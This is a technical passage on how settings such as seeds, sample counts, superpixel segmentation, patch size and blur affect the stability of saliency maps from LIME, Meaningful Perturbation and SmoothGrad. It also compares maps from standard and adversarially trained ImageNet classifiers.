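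The simplest way to reduce LIME's variation between seeds is to draw more samples, though halving the error takes four times as many. Someone who has already run LIME ten times to check its stability can average the ten maps without running the model again. If the runs used the same superpixels and 1,000 samples each, the average is about as accurate as one map from 10,000 samples.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) developed S-LIME to choose the number of samples automatically. It adds features to the explanation one at a time. At each step, it uses a statistical test to estimate whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up in a fresh set of samples, and draws more samples if the result is doubtful. In the earlier example with *s* = 0.1, reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5 per cent takes about 2,200 samples for targets 0.01 apart, about 8,700 for targets 0.005 apart and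 more than 200,000 for targets 0.001 apart.

S-LIME uses most of its computation on near-ties between features, whose order is least likely to matter to the user. It needs an upper limit on the sample count, because no number of samples can settle an exact tie. Tan and colleagues note that its stability requires substantially more computing time. Its test covers only sampling error, so a stable ranking still depends on the superpixels and the kernel width.

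Visani and colleagues proposed two stability indices, both computed by running LIME several times on the same case. The first measures how consistently the runs select the same features. The second measures how often the confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. Valid 95 per cent intervals from two independent runs overlap about 99 per cent of the time at any sample count, so a high value on the second index shows that the intervals are realistic but not that they are narrow.

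OptiLIME (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) chooses the kernel width by balancing quality of fit against stability. A narrow kernel usually lets the linear model fit the classifier better, while a wide one makes the coefficients more stable. The user sets a minimum quality of fit instead of a width, and the program searches for the width that gives the most stable explanation at that quality. The search requires many LIME fits. Because the chosen width can differ from case to case, two explanations may describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

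The penalty can make such a search unreliable. The trade-off assumes that LIME fits well at narrow widths, but in their Euclidean setting, Tan and colleagues found that its quality of fit there was close to zero. The penalty had flattened the linear model until it predicted nearly the same value for every copy. A search for the width should therefore use a much weaker penalty or none.

Other repairs replace the random masks. DLIME groups the training data into clusters and fits the linear model to the cluster nearest the case, which removes the seed. It needs access to the training data, and Tan and colleagues note that the cluster may not reflect how the classifier behaves near the case. ALIME computes its weights in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Tan and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.80 for ALIME at a width of 0.25 and 0.64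 at a width of 5, both with 1,024 samples. ALIME requires a suitable autoencoder, and its weights can also vanish if the copies are far from the original.

Stratified sampling addresses a different weakness of the coin tosses. Suppose a classifier recognises an object only when at least 40 of 50 superpixels are visible. A random mask keeps that many about once in 84,000 draws, so a run of 1,000 samples has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of including one. In the other runs, the classifier recognises the object in the original image but in none of the masked copies. The fit then has almost no information about which superpixels matter, and the order of the scores depends mostly on chance.

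Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024 to divide the masks into groups, or strata, by how many superpixels they keep, and to sample from every group. The sample then includes lightly and heavily masked copies that coin tosses would almost never produce. To keep LIME's original target, the program must weight each group by how common it is among all possible masks. Masks that keep 45 of 50 superpixels make up about two in a billion, so their influence on the scores is tiny. Sampling equally from all 51 groups also leaves fewer samples for the common masks. If the classifier's output varies equally within every group, 1,000 stratified samples estimate an average about as precisely as 250 ordinary ones. The method helps when the output varies mainly among the lightly masked copies. Dropping the weighting would give those copies more influence, but LIME would then estimate a different target.

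### Ten runs on a hundred images

The July 2026 test on ImageNet images in *Inpainting Insights* found LIME more consistent than the SAM study did, with a Kendall's W of 0.889, or an average rank correlation of about 0.88. The test used Inception v3, an older convolutional network like those in the SAM study, and explained the network's most probable class for each image. The runs generally used the LIME package's default settings, which include cosine distance, a kernel width of 0.25 and 1,000 samples.

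The SSIM values of 0.59 and 0.56 from Bansal and colleagues need not contradict this, because the tests measured different parts of the map. *Inpainting Insights* ranked only the ten superpixels with the largest average weight. These have some of the largest target scores, and the gaps between large scores are usually wider than those between the many scores near zero. With *s* = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, a correlation of 0.88 requires the targets of the ten regions to have a standard deviation of only about 0.017. The ranks of the weaker regions in the same image could still vary widely from run to run.

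SSIM covers the whole map and is particularly sensitive to these weaker regions. In a 224 × 224 pixel image with 50 superpixels, about two thirds of the usual 7 × 7 windows lie entirely within one superpixel. Each map is constant inside such a window, so SSIM there depends only on the two constant values. A strong region that scores 0.9 under one seed and 0.8 under another gets an SSIM of 0.99, while a weak one that scores 0.05 and −0.05 gets −0.85, although both pairs differ by 0.1 of the largest score. If the strongest region in the image has an unscaled score of 0.1, sampling error at 500 to 1,000 samples can cause such sign changes.

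The sample count may explain some of the remaining difference. If the SAM study drew 500 masks per map in its seed test, its error variance was twice that of a run with 1,000. The networks and superpixel algorithms also differed. Computing both measures on the same set of maps would show how much each factor contributes.

The two results are therefore compatible. At 1,000 samples, different seeds tend to give fairly similar answers about which few regions support a prediction. The scores of the remaining regions, including whether they count for or against the class, are much less reliable. It is safer to compare several seeds, or use several thousand samples, before interpreting the negative areas of a LIME map.

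## Superpixel counts, patch sizes and blurred masks

The LIME tests described so far kept the superpixels fixed between runs. Redrawing them changes which parts of the image a mask can remove, and therefore what LIME estimates, so drawing more samples does not average out the difference. The sliding patch and Meaningful Perturbation also remove parts of the image, and their maps depend in the same way on patch size and blur strength, respectively.

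### How splitting an object lowers its scores

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derived LIME's target for some very simple classifiers. One is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If LIME fills masked superpixels with black, the detector returns 1 only when every superpixel containing part of the shape is visible.

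With a wide kernel, every masked copy counts equally, and the target for a superpixel is

2(E[*f* | this superpixel is visible] − E[*f*]),

where E is the average over random masks. Suppose the shape lies across *p* superpixels. All of them are visible in 1/2^*p* of the copies, or in 1/2^(*p* − 1) of the copies that contain a given one of them. The target for each is therefore 2(1/2^(*p* − 1) − 1/2^*p*), which equals 1/2^(*p* − 1):

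- For *p* = 1, it is 2(1 − 1/2) = 1.
- For *p* = 2, it is 2(1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2.
- For *p* = 3, it is 2(1/4 − 1/8) = 1/4.

The halving occurs even if only a small part of the shape crosses a border. Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit with five runs of 1,000 samples, and the measured scores agreed well with it.

The table adds the sum of the scores and the sampling error, which follows from the earlier formula 2*s*/√*N*.

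| Superpixels sharing the shape | Score of each | Sum of the scores | Standard error of a score at 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

When the shape lies across three or more superpixels, adding up their scores does not recover its importance. When it lies across ten, each score is no larger than its standard error, so a finer segmentation can also make the map more sensitive to the seed.

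The number of superpixels can also change the ranking. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to the probability if it detects one shape and 0.4 if it detects another. LIME's target for a sum of two functions is the sum of their targets, so the shapes score 0.6 and 0.4 if each fits inside one superpixel. If a finer segmentation cuts only the stronger shape in two, its halves score 0.3 each, and the weaker shape ranks first.

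The formula describes a classifier that needs the whole shape. A classifier that needs any one of the *p* parts produces the same scores, because 2(1 − (1 − 1/2^*p*)) is also 1/2^(*p* − 1). Low scores spread over an object may therefore mean that every part is necessary or that almost any part is enough. In a linear classifier with a fixed fill colour, cutting a superpixel in two divides its score between the pieces. Image networks probably combine all three behaviours.

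By default, LIME masks a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour. Smaller superpixels have averages closer to their original pixels, so masking changes them less. If each superpixel were a single pixel, masking would change nothing and every score would be zero. With this fill, raising the number of superpixels therefore changes how thoroughly LIME removes a region as well as where it cuts the image.

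### The number and shape of the regions

There is no standard number of superpixels. Bansal and colleagues used 50 in their main tests, while *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* sets an upper limit of 150 and lets the SLIC algorithm determine the number for each image. Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm, produced about 60 per photograph in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments.

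The shape of the regions matters even when their number stays the same. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a regular grid of 49 squares with 49 SLIC superpixels on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three older networks. They hid the pixels in order of score, once from lowest to highest and once from highest to lowest, and took the difference between the two runs' average class probabilities. A larger difference means the map ranks the pixels better. LIME scored 15.0 per cent with the grid and 17.4 with SLIC. Replacing LIME's scoring formula with any of three others, while keeping the SLIC regions, gave 17.1 to 18.0.

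The regions therefore mattered more than the formula, and the number of masks mattered more than either. With random masks, LIME scored 6.8 per cent at 50 masks and 24.1 per cent at 400.

### Regions on scanned documents

Superpixel algorithms group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which suits photographs better than pages of text. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tests other ways of dividing a page. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scans from RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Some versions added a grid to cover the rest of the page.

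Each explanation used between 100 and 8,000 masks, with the masked regions filled with black. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between repeated runs and *R*², the share of the variation in the network's output that LIME's linear model reproduces.

| Regions | Correlation between runs | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
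| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The results support the number of regions as a simpler explanation for the consistency than regions that follow the structure of a document, to which the paper attributes much of the improvement over superpixels. Consistency fell as the number of regions in an image rose. The most consistent map came from the 4 × 4 grid, whose 16 rectangles ignore where the text is, while text boxes with the finest grid were less consistent than SLIC.

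The vanishing weights that Tan and colleagues described probably do not explain this pattern. The study used Euclidean distance with a kernel width of 1, but its printed formula omits the usual square on the distance, which keeps the weights nearly equal for any number of regions. If the program had squared the distance, a page with 71 regions would have kept only about a millionth of its effective samples, and SLIC would have been very unlikely to reach 0.79.

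*R*² is harder to interpret because a linear model with more regions can fit more noise, which raises its *R*² even if the scores mean nothing. This may be why quickshift has a higher *R*² than SLIC despite its much lower consistency.

A flaw in the collection provides better evidence for drawing regions around the text. Many documents carry an identification code that reveals their category, so a network can learn to rely on the code instead of the content. In a check of 60 images, the text-box version ranked the code first in 15. For those 15 images, SLIC ranked the code among the top five regions in only five, and about 39th on average in the other ten. Superpixels can merge a small code with the background or split it across several regions.

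The researchers chose these 15 images because the text boxes had found the code, and they do not report how often SLIC found a code that the boxes missed. The comparison therefore shows that superpixels can hide a shortcut, but not how often each method would find one.

### Regions chosen by a person or another network

Photographs pose a similar problem when objects overlap. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, point out that one superpixel may contain parts of different objects, and that noise in the image can move the superpixel borders. Their tool lets the user outline an object, such as a skin lesion, and then divides the inside and the outside into superpixels separately. The scores can then depend on the outline, so two doctors who draw different outlines may get different scores from the same network.

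Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, automate this step with Segment Anything, a network trained to find objects in images. The user can treat a car as one region or divide it into parts such as doors and windscreen. The method still has settings, including how densely to place the points that prompt the network, how far to divide objects, and the minimum segment size, which they set to 500 pixels. They acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the classifier works. If a classifier relies on the texture of a road and part of a wheel, regions that follow whole objects will not isolate that combination.

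### The sliding patch

The sliding patch avoids segmentation by removing a square of fixed size. The version in the SAM study works as follows:

1. Record the classifier's probability for the original image.
2. Cover one corner with a grey square of *p* × *p* pixels and record the drop in probability.
3. Move the square by three pixels and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
4. Enlarge the resulting grid of values to the size of the image.

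With a 224 × 224 pixel image and a 29-pixel patch, the grid has 66 × 66 positions, so the classifier runs 4,356 times. None of this is random, so maps made with different patch sizes differ only because each size measures a different quantity.

Bansal and colleagues showed the effect of patch size with tennis balls on a black background. One ball was 19 pixels wide and the other 84, and the patches were 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide. For the large ball, the maps were blank at 5, 17 and 29 pixels. Even the 29-pixel patch hides only about 15 per cent of that ball, and the network still recognised the rest.

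For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. A patch of width *p*, moved one pixel at a time along a line, touches a ball of width *w* at *w* + *p* − 1 positions. This is 23 positions for the smallest patch and 71 for the largest, nearly four times the width of the ball. The map records each drop at the patch's centre, so it can show a drop where there is only black background.

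A black background is an easy setting, because nothing else in the image can support the prediction. In a photograph, the network may also use the tennis court or the racket, which makes a blank map more likely. In Bansal and colleagues' photograph of a large white fence, even the 53-pixel patch barely lowered the probability. A blank map may therefore mean only that the patch was too small to remove enough of the evidence.

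Across the 1,735 photographs, the standard ResNet-50 had a higher average SSIM than the standard GoogLeNet, at 0.96 against 0.92 when the patch size changed by one pixel and 0.82 against 0.62 over the wide range of sizes. ResNet-50's higher values may partly reflect flat maps, because the researchers did not rescale the sliding-patch maps, so small drops in probability stay small.

Step 4 may also contribute to the differences. The centre of a 53-pixel patch is always at least about 26 pixels from the edge of the image. If the software stretches the grid over the whole image without adding a margin, as the description suggests, an object 50 pixels from the left edge appears about 31 pixels from it with a 53-pixel patch and about 49 pixels from it with a 5-pixel patch. Placing each value at the centre of its patch would remove this shift.

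Running several patch sizes and showing all the maps is a reasonable precaution. A region that appears only with large patches may contain evidence that smaller patches only partly cover, or it may be background around a small object. The maps from smaller patches help distinguish these two cases.

### Learning what to blur

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimisation program choose what to remove. The program looks for the smallest area that makes the class probability collapse when blurred. In the notation of the SAM study, the mask *m* has a value between 0 (leave the pixel alone) and 1 (blur it fully), and the program minimises

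*λ*₁ Σ *m* + *λ*₂ TV(*m*) + E[*f*(blurred image)].

The first term penalises the area of the mask, and TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The last term is the class probability, averaged over small random shifts of the image. Fong and Vedaldi added the shifts and the penalty on abrupt changes because the program otherwise found patterns that lowered the class probability without hiding the object, such as swirls along the rim of a cup. They also optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it, which rules out fine patterns.

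By default, the program starts from a blurred circle in the middle of the image and takes 300 steps, each changing the mask in the direction that lowers the total. A downhill search like this cannot get stuck at a poor solution if the total is convex, meaning that its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The total is generally not convex when one of its terms is an image network, so the search may miss the best mask.

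A match has a head and a stick, and suppose a network needs to see both. Let the blur on them be *m*₁ and *m*₂, the probability (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂), and the cost

(1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) + 0.1(*m*₁ + *m*₂).

Blurring only the head or only the stick gives a loss of 0.1. Blurring each by half gives a loss of 0.35, so the loss function is not convex. The table shows a search with a step size of 0.01 that starts with slightly more blur on the head.

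| Steps | Blur on the head | Blur on the stick | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 750 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The mask highlights both parts after 100 steps but only the head after 750. If the starting mask has 0.50 on the head and 0.60 on the stick, the search ends with only the stick. The seed sets the starting mask, so it determines which of two equally good solutions the user sees.

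The blur radius changes how much a mask can hide. A weak blur leaves large shapes recognisable, so the mask may have to cover more of the object, or may be unable to hide it. A strong blur removes those shapes too. Two programs with the same radius can also produce different images at intermediate mask values. Fong and Vedaldi vary the width of the blur with the mask value, while Bansal and colleagues describe mixing the original with one fully blurred copy.

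### What the sweeps found

Bansal and colleagues varied these three settings separately. For the seed, they replaced the default circle with random starting masks, arguing that a central circle favours ImageNet photographs, where the object is usually in the middle. The masks from four other seeds had an average SSIM of 0.74 with the seed 0 mask for the standard GoogLeNet, and 0.72 for the standard ResNet-50. These values are higher than those for LIME's seeds, but Meaningful Perturbation's masks can contain large empty areas, which raise SSIM, so the higher values do not mean that the method is steadier.

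Increasing the blur radius from 5 to 30 tended to make the masks for the standard ResNet-50 noisier and more scattered. The masks at 10, 150 and 450 steps also differed considerably from the mask at the default 300. The averages for both sweeps appear only in plots.

Taking more steps does not always make the mask stable. In one run on a photograph of a studio couch, the standard ResNet-50's mask looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449. The default stopping point falls between two of the noisy masks. Bansal and colleagues picked this photograph because it showed one of the largest differences between the standard and the robust network, so it is an extreme case.

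Different seeds can end at different masks because the problem has several solutions, but a mask could keep changing late in a run even if the problem were convex. The default learning rate of 0.1 allows large moves for values between 0 and 1, and the random shifts change the function slightly at every step. Reducing the learning rate towards the end would probably help, as would keeping the mask with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

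### Averaging over seeds

Averaging LIME maps from several seeds is equivalent to drawing more samples, and the average approaches the target. In the match example, the target is 0.5 for the head and 0.5 for the stick, which is the result when a shape is split between two superpixels.

Averaging Meaningful Perturbation masks over many random starts would also give about 0.5 for each part if half the searches ended at the head and half at the stick. But the average mask does not minimize the method's objective. Its loss is 0.35 instead of 0.1, and the network's output probability is 0.25 instead of zero. The average reflects how often the search ended at each part, which depends on how the user draws the starting masks as well as on the network.

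Comparing the losses of the final masks is more useful, provided the runs share all settings except the seed. If one mask has a clearly lower loss than the others, the other searches stopped at worse solutions, and the user can discard their masks. If two different masks have about the same loss, the network's prediction depends on both areas, and the user should see both.

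## Standard and adversarially trained classifiers compared

The SAM study results described so far are for standard classifiers. Bansal and colleagues also ran their tests on adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and they conclude in their abstract that explanations for robust classifiers are "surprisingly more robust". The evidence is strong for SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation, which use the network's gradients, but much weaker for LIME and the sliding patch, which do not.

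### The two robust networks

Bansal and colleagues adversarially trained GoogLeNet for 90 passes through ImageNet. They limited the total change to an image to a length (ℓ2 norm) of 3 and used seven search steps, each of length 0.5.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, attacked what appear to be the same robust networks, with the same limit and number of steps. The table combines their results with the clean accuracies from the SAM study. Confidence is the average probability a network gives to the correct class on images that both of its versions label correctly.

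| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, standard | 68.9% | 0.1% | 0.78 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 50.9% | 31.2% | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.6% | 0.4% | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 56.3% | 36.1% | 0.56 |

Adversarial training lowered each network's accuracy by 18 or 19 percentage points, and the attack still succeeded against the robust versions on most images. The robust networks are also less confident in their correct predictions, which affects some of the comparisons below.

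The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The standard networks came ready-made from the PyTorch library, so their training may differ in other ways too, and there is only one network of each kind.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the average SSIM between the reference map and the maps at other values of each setting.

| Setting | GoogLeNet, standard | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust |
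|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad sample count | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Patch side, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LIME seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Patch side, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

With SmoothGrad, the gap to a perfect score is about ten times smaller for the robust networks than for the standard ones. When the seed varies, the gap is five to six times smaller for Meaningful Perturbation, but it shrinks by less than a third for LIME. With the wide range of patch sizes, the robust GoogLeNet scores only slightly higher than the standard one, and the robust ResNet-50 scores much lower than its standard counterpart.

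For SmoothGrad, the other two similarity measures agree with SSIM. The robust networks scored close to 1 on all three when the sample count changed. On the image where the standard ResNet-50 scored only 0.36, the robust one scored 0.92. The total pixel difference between the robust network's 50-sample and 800-sample maps for that image was less than a fifth of the standard network's.

The robust networks' maps also changed less when Bansal and colleagues varied SmoothGrad's noise scale σ. For GoogLeNet, as mentioned earlier, the Spearman correlations differed 2.5-fold. For ResNet-50, they show the example with the largest gap, where the SSIM was 0.85 for the robust network and 0.23 for the standard one. More noise made the robust network's maps smoother but the standard network's noisier. Adding noise smooths the average that SmoothGrad estimates, but 50 samples may be enough to show this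 only for the robust network, whose sampling error is smaller.

Meaningful Perturbation uses the network's gradient to decide where to blur the image. Bansal and colleagues found that its search settled within about ten steps on the robust networks, while the default is 300 steps. When they varied the number of steps, the robust networks' masks were 1.4 times as similar to each other, measured by SSIM, as the standard networks' masks were. On the photograph of a studio couch, the standard ResNet-50's loss kept fluctuating, with a peak around step 100.

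A larger blur radius made the robust ResNet-50's masks smoother and more concentrated, but made the standard network's masks more scattered. Someone who compares the two networks at a single radius could therefore mistake an effect of the radius for a difference between the networks. When only the seed changed, the robust networks' masks were 1.22 times as consistent as the standard networks' masks, averaged over the three similarity measures.

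The robust networks' lower confidence may account for part of this advantage. The search weighs the area of the mask against the remaining class probability. If the probability starts at 0.56 instead of 0.89, there is less to gain from a large mask, and small masks leave empty areas that raise SSIM. Lower confidence is probably not the whole explanation, because all three measures favoured the robust networks when the number of steps changed.

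### Where the advantage is small or reversed

For LIME, the robust networks had higher SSIM than the standard ones, but Bansal and colleagues describe the difference as not significant for either the seed or the sample count. They explain that the robust networks' advantage was not consistent across the three similarity measures. They also found no significant improvement when they repeated the experiments with 150 superpixels instead of 50.

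The abstract's general claim therefore needs a qualification for LIME. The SSIM gap of 0.11 to 0.13 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images, but it may not mean that LIME ranks the regions more consistently for robust networks. If one superpixel dominates a robust network's map, scaling flattens the rest, which raises SSIM without making the order of the weaker regions more stable. Alternatively, the robust networks' outputs may be closer to linear in the masks, which would reduce the sampling error itself.

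The reversal for ResNet-50 with the wide range of patch sizes may arise because the sliding-patch maps keep their original scale. A network's probability *p* changes with its underlying class score at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). At the average confidences above, this rate is 0.10 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.25 for the robust one, so the same drop in class score would lower the robust network's probability about 2.5 times as much. The standard network's maps would then be flatter than the robust network's and so score a higher SSIM.

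For GoogLeNet, the corresponding rates are 0.17 and 0.25, a ratio of only about 1.5, which fits with the lack of a reversal in that model. Average confidences are only a rough guide to individual images, so this explanation needs to be tested by recomputing the maps from class scores instead of probabilities and checking whether the reversal remains.

### Why SmoothGrad is steadier on a robust network

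If a network's gradient hardly varies near the image, SmoothGrad's noisy copies all give almost the same gradient, so a few samples are enough. Changing σ also has little effect, because the average gradient is about the same over a narrow neighbourhood as over a wide one.

The single-pixel functions *f* = *x* + 0.2 sin(10*x*) and *f* = *x* + 0.02 sin(10*x*) rise at the same overall rate, but the ripple in the second is ten times smaller. For each function, the table gives SmoothGrad's target at *x* = 0 and the typical sampling error with 50 samples.

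| Noise scale σ | Large ripple: target | Large ripple: error | Small ripple: target | Small ripple: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | none | 1.20 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.21 | 0.13 | 1.12 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

Shrinking the ripple reduces both effects tenfold. As σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the target falls by 1.19 for the function with the large ripple and by 0.12 for the function with the small one.

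Adversarial training encourages this kind of smoothness. For a small change of length *r*, an attack can raise the network's error by at most about *r* times the length of the error's gradient, so the training favours networks with short gradients. The large ripple moves the output by at most 0.2 in either direction, but it adds as much as 2 to the slope. Removing such ripples makes attacks much less effective and changes the output only a little.

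In the SAM study, the researchers divided each map by its largest score, so halving every gradient would leave the scaled map unchanged. The maps would be steadier only if the gradient varied less in proportion to its size.

Bansal and colleagues measured this variation by adding noise with a scale of 0.1 to each image and comparing the plain gradients before and after. For a photograph of a goblet, their conference poster gives an SSIM of 0.22 for the standard GoogLeNet and 0.74 for the robust one, and 0.47 and 0.81 for the standard and robust ResNet-50. The robust networks' plain gradients showed the outline of the goblet without smoothing.

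Over the whole dataset, the average Spearman correlation between the two gradients was about 36 times higher for the robust networks than for the standard ones. The ratio is this large because the standard networks' average was close to zero. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, that average was at most about 0.028, which means the noise left their ranking of the pixels almost unrelated to the original one.

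This test is close to running SmoothGrad with a single sample, so the earlier correlation formula can illustrate the effect of a difference this large. Suppose that single noisy gradients correlate at 0.02 in a standard network and at 0.72 in a robust one, a ratio of 36. Two 50-sample maps from different seeds would then correlate at about 0.51 for the standard network and 0.99 for the robust one. With only five samples, the robust network's maps would correlate at about 0.93. These figures are only illustrative, because the study compared each noisy gradient with the clean one and used rank correlations.

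Theory makes the same connection between smoothness and steady maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, consider a model with one layer, *f*(*x*) = *H*(*w*·*x*), where *w* is a list of weights and *H* a smooth function. Its gradient is *H*′(*w*·*x*)*w*. If the image changes by *δ*, the gradient changes by at most

*C*‖*w*‖ |*w*·*δ*| ≤ *C*‖*w*‖² ‖*δ*‖,

where *C* is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of *H*, a measure of its curvature. Less curvature and smaller weights therefore mean a steadier gradient. The bound does not cover deep networks with ReLU units, whose slopes can jump, but it helps to explain why noise can have less effect than its length suggests.

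### Noise much longer than the training covered

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad's noise with σ = 0.15 has a length of about 0.15 × √150,528, or 58. Adversarial training within a distance of 3 steadies the gradient even at this much larger distance, which may seem odd.

This happens because random noise spreads its length over all 150,528 directions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.15 along any one of them. In the one-layer model, the gradient depends on the image only through *w*·*x*. The noise typically changes this by 0.15‖*w*‖, while an attack that puts its full length of 3 in the direction of *w* changes it by 3‖*w*‖. Adversarial training therefore covers changes along *w* 20 times as large as those the noise typically makes.

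A deep network responds to many directions. Within any *k* perpendicular directions, the noise moves the image by about 0.15√*k*, which reaches 3 when *k* is 400. The argument therefore works if the network's behaviour near an image depends mainly on at most a few hundred directions. At σ = 0.3, the limit drops to 100 directions. Slight curvature in the remaining directions could also add up, so the argument does not guarantee steady gradients. The measurements at a noise scale of 0.1, where the noise already has a length of about 39, are better evidence.

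These lengths assume that σ is a fraction of the pixel range. The SAM study does not state this, but Xplique and InterpretDL, another explanation library, both define σ this way. If the program added the noise after the usual ImageNet preprocessing, the noise would have a length of about 13, still more than four times the training limit.

The robust networks originally required different preprocessing from the standard ones, and the README for the study's code mentions support for both kinds. If the robust networks had received unscaled pixels and the standard ones had received preprocessed values, the same σ would have meant about four times as much noise for the robust networks. That would probably have made their maps less steady, so it is unlikely to explain their higher scores.

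### Why masks are different

Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust networks show no consistent advantage with LIME because their training covered changes to pixels but not to whole patches or superpixels. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that greying out a pixel changes each of its three colour values by 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | Approximate length |
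|---|---|
| Limit in adversarial training | 3 |
| Enlarging a grey patch from 53 to 54 pixels | 4.5 |
| Adding a 29-pixel patch | 13 |
| Greying out one of 50 superpixels | 14 |
| Greying out half the image | 69 |

Masking half of an image moves it about as far from the original as adding SmoothGrad's noise does. But the noise mostly moves the image in directions that a robust network hardly responds to, whereas a mask can remove a dog's head, which any network that recognises dogs should respond to.

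The table also suggests why the robust networks did better when the patch size changed by a single pixel. The extra row and column of grey pixels change the image by only slightly more than the training limit. A robust network has learned to ignore changes of about this size, but a standard one may react to them. The changes are far larger over the wide range of patch sizes, and there the robust networks lose this advantage.

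### When smoothing makes two networks look alike

SmoothGrad makes the maps of a standard network easier to read, but can also make them look like those of a robust network. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of each standard network with the plain gradient of its robust version. As they increased the sample count from 0 (the plain gradient) to 800, the average SSIM rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. The other two measures also rose for both pairs of networks.

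Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network, had a larger effect. Its maps for the standard ResNet-50 had an average SSIM of 0.377 with the robust ResNet-50's plain gradients, compared with 0.239 for the standard network's plain gradients.

The same trend appeared when integrated gradients maps of the standard networks were compared with the robust networks' gradients multiplied by the image. In one example, the SSIM rose from 0.79 to 0.88 as the number of trials increased from 0 to 100. It was high from the start, probably because both methods multiply by the same image, which gives their maps a common pattern regardless of the network.

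Bansal and colleagues warn that similar smoothed maps could mislead users into thinking the two networks behave alike, even though an almost invisible attack on the image fools the standard network nearly every time. That network's sensitivity to tiny pixel changes shows up as noise in its plain gradient, and smoothing hides the noise.

Two networks trained on the same photographs probably respond to some of the same features, such as the outline of a goblet. Averaging removes sampling error from one of the maps, which makes any shared pattern easier to detect, so the rise in similarity does not mean that the smoothed map is wrong. If the variance of a single sample is 50 times that of the target, raising the sample count from 50 to 800 increases the correlation with any fixed map that shares some pattern with the target by a factor of about 1.37.

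SmoothGrad also estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the standard classifier. Blurring removes some of the same ripples that adversarial training suppresses, so it is unsurprising that the smoothed map moves towards the robust network's gradient. The similarity also remained modest, at only about 0.33 (1.4 times 0.239). The plain gradient is a better guide to whether a network is sensitive to small pixel changes, and attacking the network is better still.

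### Robust networks of other designs

Nourelahi and colleagues tested more networks than the SAM study, but they measured the quality of the maps, not how the maps change with the settings. They compared standard and robust versions of five convolutional designs using nine explanation methods, and tuned the settings of the masking methods for each network. Their tests included counting how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the main object, and measuring how well a box derived from the map overlaps with the human-drawn one.

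The robust networks scored significantly higher on both tests with the three gradient-based methods. Scores did not differ significantly for masking methods such as LIME, or for methods that combine the network's internal feature maps. The gradient-based methods and LIME therefore show the same pattern for quality as they did for stability in the SAM study. Meaningful Perturbation does not, because Nourelahi and colleagues class it as a masking method, and masking methods as a group did not locate objects significantly better on robust networks.

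The study also included two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, a method called AdvProp. Their accuracy on clean images was 77.0 and 77.3 per cent, slightly above the standard network's 76.2. In one example, their gradient maps looked less noisy than the standard network's but noisier than the fully robust network's. Steadier gradients may therefore not always come with as large a loss of accuracy as in the SAM study. Testing SmoothGrad's settings on AdvProp networks would show whether this also applies to its maps.

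### Can adversarial training make maps brittle?

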